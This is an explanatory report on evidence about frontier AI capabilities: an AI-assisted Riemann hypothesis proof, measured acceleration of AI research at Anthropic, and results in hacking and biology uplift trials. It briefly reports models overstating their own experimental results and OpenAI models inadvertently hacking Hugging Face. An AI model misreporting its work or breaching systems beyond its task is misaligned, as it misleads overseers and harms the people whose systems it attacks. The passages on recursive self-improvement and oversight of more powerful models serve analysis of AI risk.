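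Correctness matters more than readability when judging an AI's abilities, because a dangerous system could use a result that no human understands. But mathematicians usually learn how original a proof is by studying its ideas, so they could certify that a proof they don't yet understand is correct long before they could say how much of it was new.

### Was it Alpöge or Claude?

Lean code doesn't record who had which idea. The best evidence about how Alpöge and Claude divided the work is Alpöge's own statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

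Alpöge says he chose the direction. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might prove the full hypothesis. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

His main example concerns the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler number system. The proof uses a function that equals zero several times at the same point, as (*x* − 1)³ does at *x* = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge and Claude used ideas from the simpler setting to consider imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* links to study primes up to a size *X*, or a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and says that there were dozens like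 it.

On this account, the human contributed the strategy and Claude contributed many of the decisive steps that completed the proof. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which benefits when people credit Claude, but few mathematicians would give away credit for the most famous theorem in their field. His account is probably honest, but it is one participant's memory of months of conversation, and the full transcripts would be better evidence.

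The final stretch started from AI-generated mathematics by another company, OpenAI. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a result about a "Stepanov determinant" from OpenAI's mass release, and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November, with the proof of the generalised hypothesis.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because the work needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The AI did receive this guidance, but that doesn't show it would have failed without it.

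An earlier attempt partly supports Marcus. In the summer, Jarred Sumner asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and guided its work. Anthropic reports that Claude failed, but raised the share of non-trivial zeros proven to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude succeeded three months later with Alpöge's guidance. The comparison is only suggestive, because by then OpenAI's October results were available and Claude may have improved.

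The paper on the summer result, Claude (2026), is also a good example of how to assign credit. It lists Claude as the author and opens with a note that Claude produced and verified the argument, Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two Anthropic mathematicians take responsibility for communicating the result. An appendix describes how the discovery happened.

The single-prompt results are better evidence of what a model can do alone. When one prompt leads to a proof, the human has contributed only the choice of problem and any hints in the prompt. People may also have discarded failures, which affects the success rate but not the ideas in the proof. The October release therefore shows that a model could solve many respectable open problems by itself, while the Riemann proof shows that a model and an expert could solve a much harder one together.

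It has become difficult to test directly whether Claude needed Alpöge. The Riemann hypothesis is now a benchmark question with a published answer, so anyone who gives it to a new model has to make sure that the model's training data ends before 20 November 2026 and that the model cannot look up the proof.

How much of the credit belongs to the model matters little for misuse, since an expert who wants to do harm can guide a model as Alpöge did. It matters much more for the fear that AI systems will improve themselves without people, since a system that needs expert guidance can advance only as fast as the experts can work.

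### Had people named the theorem as a warning sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, reacted to the proof by calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He said it was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as a warning. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. Nobody could make a bomb from that uranium yet, but the same process might soon enrich it enough for one.

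Whether people really named the problem in advance matters because AI may have solved only the easiest of thousands of open problems. Someone who looks only at the successes will overestimate how hard a problem AI can solve. A problem that people picked beforehand avoids most of this selection bias.

The best-known early example doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is given the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to help with the calculation (recounted in Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Bostrom's point is that a harmless goal can lead to disaster, and any very hard problem would have illustrated it. The proof would also come too late to be a warning sign, because his AI can dismantle planets before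 it can finish the proof.

The scenario is older than Bostrom's book. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* traces it to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and possibly to Marvin Minsky. The LessWrong page describes the danger as a failure to give an AI the right motives, so these versions don't treat a proof as evidence of ability either.

Some people did name a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of ability, but the clear examples are recent. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland as saying in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". Two years later, Sutherland was among the first to check the proof. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) shows an earlier post in which Yudkowsky named such a proof as a dangerous threshold. Häggström also remembered a 2019 essay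 by Scott Alexander as an example, then found that Alexander had written about P versus NP instead.

Yudkowsky is therefore right that people named the theorem in advance, but his phrase "over three decades" mixes warnings about an AI's goals with predictions about its abilities. His argument about selection still holds, because a few predictions from 2024 still came before the result, and only a handful of open problems were as famous.

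A milestone named in advance can still be a poor one. Douglas Hofstadter named championship chess in 1979, and Deep Blue reached it without general intelligence. The theorem matters most as a milestone if proving it required an ability that is dangerous outside mathematics. In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians prized such problems because a solution would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a connection between distant fields. According to an early reading by the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. That suggests unusual breadth, but only within mathematics.

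Williams raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. Lean can check a proof immediately, so a model can correct its mistakes over thousands of attempts, whereas a wedding happens only once and the guests may disagree about whether it went well.

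This limit would be less reassuring than it sounds. Yudkowsky claims that the methods will make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including parts of AI research. He and Williams could therefore both be right, and Williams notes that proving the hypothesis resembles the optimisation that makes AI models more capable. Some people responded to the proof by saying the hypothesis must have been easier than expected. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may also turn out to be "easier than expected".

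Snider accepts that AI research may soon speed up but thinks the proof is good news for safety. In his view, AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the wider world, and Claude could work on the problem for weeks without supervision or any reported misbehaviour. Researchers might therefore use such models to work out how to control more powerful ones.

One successful project is weak evidence of trustworthiness, especially if success means only that nobody has reported a problem. The larger problem is that safety research has no equivalent of Lean. A model that invents a faster training method can run it and measure the result, but there is no such test for a proposed way to keep a superintelligence honest, and people may not discover that the proposal was wrong until they have relied on it.

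## Are language models speeding up AI research?

Mastery of AI research by models would matter more than mastery of mathematics, because faster AI research would produce better models sooner, and those models could speed up the research again. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and it is a major reason some people expect superintelligence to arrive quickly.

Suppose developers need 12 months to build the next generation of models, and each generation doubles the speed of research. The three after that take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later generation arrives within two years of the start. But if each generation also takes twice as much work as the one before, every generation takes 12 months. Evidence that models speed up research therefore isn't enough to show that progress will keep accelerating, because that depends on the size of the speed-up and on how fast good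 ideas become harder to find.

### How slow steps limit the whole

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else, a week's work takes 0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher is only 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, then

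overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The formula assumes that every hour of thinking goes with a fixed amount of code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this isn't true of Anthropic's staff. If coding had been half their work, a fixed ratio would have let them at most double their code output, because the other half would still have taken as long. Yet they merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Unless most of the extra code is useless, they have changed the ratio, perhaps by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

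Kwa therefore uses the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which one kind of work can partly replace another. With equal weights, research output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5, so eight times as much code, with no change in the other work, gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the output.

Researchers also need computing power to run their experiments. Kwa borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to

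labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. To progress twice as fast, they need to be 3.5 times as productive.

Cotra thinks doubling the rate of AI progress would require a much larger speed-up of researchers, perhaps tenfold, because better algorithms are only one source of better models. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If training compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient instead of three times, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra gives labour and computing power equal weight in finding better algorithms, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, which is ninefold for a threefold speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which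 raises the amount of labour needed over time.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The figure means researchers do everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading, which is worth far more than giving each of them nine assistants.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tried to measure whether research at a leading developer had sped up. METR's evaluators, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

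METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of that access, which also lists measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data.

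Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The table shows how fast scores have risen since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
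| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choices such as which models to include and how to treat the spread of difficulty among tasks. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to what we can conclude from the public data.

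METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

So far AI has mostly helped people do research. METR reports that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

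Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to disclose where redactions affected its findings, and it says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is especially hard to check, because Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for it.

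Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

There is some reason to think METR was not simply repeating a flattering company claim. Anthropic had said publicly in August that the speed-up was less than twofold. After METR published its report, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said that many of its conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

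### What else could have caused the rise?

Progress after a slow period looks fast by comparison, and Anthropic may have had a slow period before late 2025. A single large advance could also look like a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that, from Anthropic's public models alone, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the underlying rate had not changed. Scores from unreleased models make this less likely because they continue the faster trend. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

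The benchmarks are another possible cause. AECI consists of well-specified tasks, and developers can train models directly on such tasks. If Anthropic got better at this in late 2025, its scores would have risen faster even without faster research. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and METR suggests this is because either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also approaching saturation, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

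METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute had been growing quickly all along, so only a change in its growth rate could explain a change in the rate of progress. But METR's conclusion does not cover the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this omission is serious. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. If AI makes labour three times as productive and the company triples its research computing to match, the pace of research triples in Greenblatt's formula, but the labour gain alone would have raised it only 1.8-fold. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra computing power separately reduces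 AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the computers only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, then AI also led to the purchase. But the need for extra computing power still limits the loop, since a company cannot repeat the gain without buying more. Tadepalli therefore sees the result as a reason to regulate research computing.

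Hiring is a simpler explanation for the speed-up, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. AI probably contributed substantially, but the public evidence is not enough to put its contribution at 80%.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's position changed quickly during 2026. In February it argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked that research could speed up substantially long before AI fully automated it.

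In August Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its pace. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were saturating, Benzinga (2026) reported. According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report Anthropic estimated a speed-up of just below 2x, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though they posed little risk of catastrophe.

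Anthropic also had to tell investors about this because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October prospectus as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core business plan. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic said it might imminently meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), the company also said it had no plan to let Claude design and build later models without substantial human oversight.

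*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects.

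Cotra concluded on 6 November, from METR's report and Anthropic's policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate of roughly doubled progress meets the threshold's requirement for rate, and its 80% figure meets the requirement for cause, which only has to be plausible. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The match on rate is inexact because the baselines differ. Anthropic's threshold compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR compared it with the rate over a particular 19 months. If those months were unusually slow, Anthropic could have doubled that rate without doubling its earlier fastest one. Tadepalli's argument about the cause matters because the threshold excludes acceleration that comes from more computing power. But the acceleration could still count as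 "substantially" due to AI even if AI's share were somewhat under half. Anthropic's declaration doesn't resolve either dispute, since the company was judging itself on evidence that it has mostly withheld.

The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

### What the companies' own measures count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish several other measures of how much research AI does. They differ enormously, partly because they count different things.

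| Measure | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | Over 80% by June 2026, over 90% in September | The author of each contribution, whether it was easy or hard |
| Anthropic's code per engineer | 8 times the 2021–2024 level in the second quarter of 2026, over 45 times the 2024 level in the third | Volume of code |
| Anthropic's research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Work that Claude led under human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
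| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks completed by agents unaided | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | Success on tasks that people handed to agents |
| Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up | 4 times in March 2026, 12 times in October | Personal impressions, from a survey and informal polls |

The share of code written by Claude is a poor measure of the pace of research. If Claude wrote every line but took as long as a person, research would be no faster. The September figure comes from Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported the June figure, along with others that are closer to measures of ability. Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a recurring test of making training code run faster, results rose from about three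 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

Code per engineer is more informative, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. One reason Kwa gives is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an early METR trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If AI code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as human code, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. With that adjustment, a version of Kwa's model in which AI helps less with important code gives a 1.8- to 2.1-fold increase in researchers' productivity.

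People also use coding agents to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. One example at METR was a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's best guess in July, taking such problems into account, was that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though some colleagues at METR dispute the assumptions.

The later 45-fold rise in code is harder to interpret than the eightfold rise. By mathematical coincidence, Kwa's model gives nearly the same answer for an eightfold rise however easily code can replace other work, from 2.75 to 2.9 across a plausible range of assumptions. For a 45-fold rise, the same assumptions give answers from about 3.7 to 12.

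Staff reports are weak evidence for a different reason: people misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's trial of experienced programmers in early 2025, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Programmers may have become better at using AI since then, but even accurate reports of speed can mislead, because finishing a task faster adds little value if the task was hardly worth doing. In a later METR survey (2026), people said that AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

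Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines a fourfold speed-up as AI being as useful as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as in code. It describes a gain that large as very unlikely for Anthropic's spring models. The 12-fold figure from October came from staff voting with emoji on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

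*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of actual tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and someone needs half an hour to check the result. If the person does the whole task after every failure, it takes an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours. The agent makes this work about 1.4 times as fast, even though it fails more often than it succeeds. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.12 hours and the agent saves no time.

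### What controlled tests found

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of self-reports by giving everyone the same task. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study compared two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. It was also a pilot with a single task, and that task's result, the script's running time, is easy to measure.

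Models have done much worse when they had to supply the idea. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models came closer but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores are poor evidence that they could have invented it.

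Kirgis et al. (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that researchers had investigated but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the combination of sound engineering and unacceptable research matches Epoch AI's finding.

One task in METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, was to design new tests of AI for METR to use. The usefulness of a test, unlike the speed of a script, cannot be measured with a clock. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports.

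### Why both sets of findings can be true

The controlled tests measure whether AI can do research alone, while METR's assessment is about whether research goes faster when people use AI. Suppose a researcher spends 20% of the time deciding what to try and judging the results, and AI doesn't help with that part. If AI makes the remaining 80% ten times faster, the researcher works 3.6 times as fast. In Greenblatt's formula, that is just enough to double the pace of research with the same computing power.

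People also limit the harm that models' failures do to the research. An agent in Epoch AI's experiment is stuck with the direction it picks, whereas an Anthropic researcher can abandon a bad suggestion after ten minutes. Likewise, OpenAI's staff can discard an agent's work on the 54% of tasks that agents fail, provided they notice the failure. Models often overstate their results, which makes failures harder to notice, so people spend some of the time saved on coding checking the models' work.

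Faster engineering can also partly make up for weak judgement. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so the team skipped some experiments. With AI's help, it now tries far more ideas. Someone who can test 20 ideas in a week needs less skill at picking the best one in advance. This works only while the experiments are small, since nobody can afford 20 full-scale training runs.

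Timing may also explain part of the difference. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, while Anthropic's staff were already using stronger unreleased models by the autumn. But timing is unlikely to explain all of it, because METR found even in October that AI could not make the most important contributions to training by itself.

The findings are harder to reconcile with Cotra's estimate that researchers have become about ten times as fast. If AI gave no help with 20% of their work and they otherwise worked the same way, they could be at most five times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to help with judgement too, or researchers would have to replace much of that judgement with trial and error. Otherwise, some of the measured acceleration must come from computing power, hiring or the benchmarks.

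## What has been shown in computer security and biology?

Skill at hacking or making biological weapons is dangerous as soon as the wrong person or AI system can use it, whereas faster AI research is dangerous mainly because of the models it may produce later. Evidence that a model has such a skill can be roughly ranked, from cheap tests to harm that has already happened.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves unproved |
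|---|---|---|
| The model answers questions | It has the relevant knowledge. | That it can apply the knowledge over many steps, or that a person could |
| The model completes a staged exercise | It can carry out a task in a prepared setting. | That it would succeed against a real target, which may have defenders and no easy weakness |
| People do better with the model in a controlled trial | It gives those people real help. | That likely attackers would gain as much, or could manage the parts the trial left out |
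| The model has effects in the world | The ability works under real conditions. | How often it works and how much people contributed |

Simple tests are better at ruling out an ability than at confirming it. A well-prompted model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide anyone through laboratory work, but one that answers them all may still be little help in practice. So when models began to pass the question tests, developers lost their easiest source of reassurance, though the results did not prove that the models were dangerous.

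In computer security, evaluators can attack a copy of a program without harming anyone. In biology, the strongest demonstration would be an outbreak, so evaluators have to stop at trials with safe substitutes.

### From staged exercises to real software

In a typical staged hacking exercise, organisers build a system with a known weakness and hide a short text that the model can reach only by breaking in. Nobody defends the system, the model can assume that a way in exists, and a careless grader may accept a trick instead of an attack. Developers have since moved their tests closer to real software. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test named after version 147 of the Firefox web browser.

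Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has published the clearest figures on flaws in software that people use. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Claude did not find all of them. The table's figures are approximate because Mozilla says that 111 of the bugs split roughly into thirds.

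| Who or what found the bug | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models | About 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods, such as bombarding the program with random input | About 37 |
| People outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore found nearly three quarters of the total. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 as high severity, meaning that ordinary use such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It published a sample of the AI-found bugs, including one that had been in the code for 20 years.

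The count is trustworthy because Mozilla's system makes the model write a test case that reproduces each bug, and engineers then have to fix it. Earlier models had produced so many false alarms that Mozilla considered them impractical. But the company credits both its improved system and better models for the change, and it had already found many serious bugs with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody knows how many bugs skilled people would have found with the same budget.

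Finding a bug also doesn't prove that an attacker could use it to break into Firefox. Mozilla assumes that a high-severity bug could be exploitable and generally doesn't build an attack to check. An attacker would usually have to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of defence, and Mozilla recorded models repeatedly trying one route that an earlier redesign had closed.

PHP is a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). OffSeq, a threat-tracking site, lists the flaws as PHP2Shell. Within five days, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation,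 according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The flaws were real and usable, but it is less clear how much of the discovery was due to the models and how much to the researchers.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent it. This is stronger evidence of what models can do by themselves than a prepared test, because nobody had set up Hugging Face's systems for the models to attack or guaranteed that they had a weakness. A single incident gives no success rate, but it shows that models can hack outside artificial exercises.

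### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most software flaws are mistakes in a particular program, and a patch fixes them. But a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses the method, however carefully the program was written.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks that Anthropic's researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other works on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that scrambles data in fewer rounds than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use.

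In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, and both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

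Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods, so independent cryptographers cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" on 2 December, but that the agency and two other federal bodies said in a statement the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be right. An attack too slow to endanger online shopping this year could still endanger government secrets that must be kept for decades, because an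 enemy can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

It is also unclear who made the discoveries. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the models, but the companies' statement credits researchers who were testing them. As with the Riemann proof, this matters more for judging what a model can do alone than for the risk of misuse. The two companies made such discoveries separately, and they warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

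### Expert-level tests in biology

Models reached expert level on biology questions well before they found flaws in Firefox. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Answering these questions requires working out what probably went wrong in an experiment, which takes more than knowing textbook facts.

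*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on staged exercises instead of questions. The tasks combine biology with software, and the leading agents match or exceed human experts. However, all of the work happens on a computer, where an agent can run a program again if the first attempt fails.

Models do worse at deciding what to do next in a real research project. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents records from real laboratories up to the moment of a decision and asked them to choose the next step. Across 20 tasks, GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints improved the answers, which suggests that the agents often had the knowledge but failed to see that it mattered. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an equally good alternative may score lower.

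### Trials with and without AI

A controlled trial compares people who have a model with similar people who have only the internet. The model can help a lot with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of accuracies. For example, multiplying the odds by 4.16 would raise an accuracy of 20% to 51%, about two and a half times as high.

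Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had the internet but no AI, and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become better biologists.

In a physical laboratory the benefit was much harder to see. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that modelled laboratory work with viruses. Half could use the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

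The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

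This is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people would have finished instead of five, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The most recent trials tested planning rather than laboratory work. In Anthropic's November exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, teams had 16 hours to write a report on a demanding scientific scenario. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. They did not base this estimate on a control group, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

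*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the company Reflection compared its own model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, as an aid to novices writing plans. That comparison suits a decision about release, because it is meant to show how much danger the new model would add to what people already have. But the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work.

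### Why exam scores and trial results differ

A model's exam score can overstate how much the model helps a beginner. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices didn't always ask the right question or recognise the best answer.

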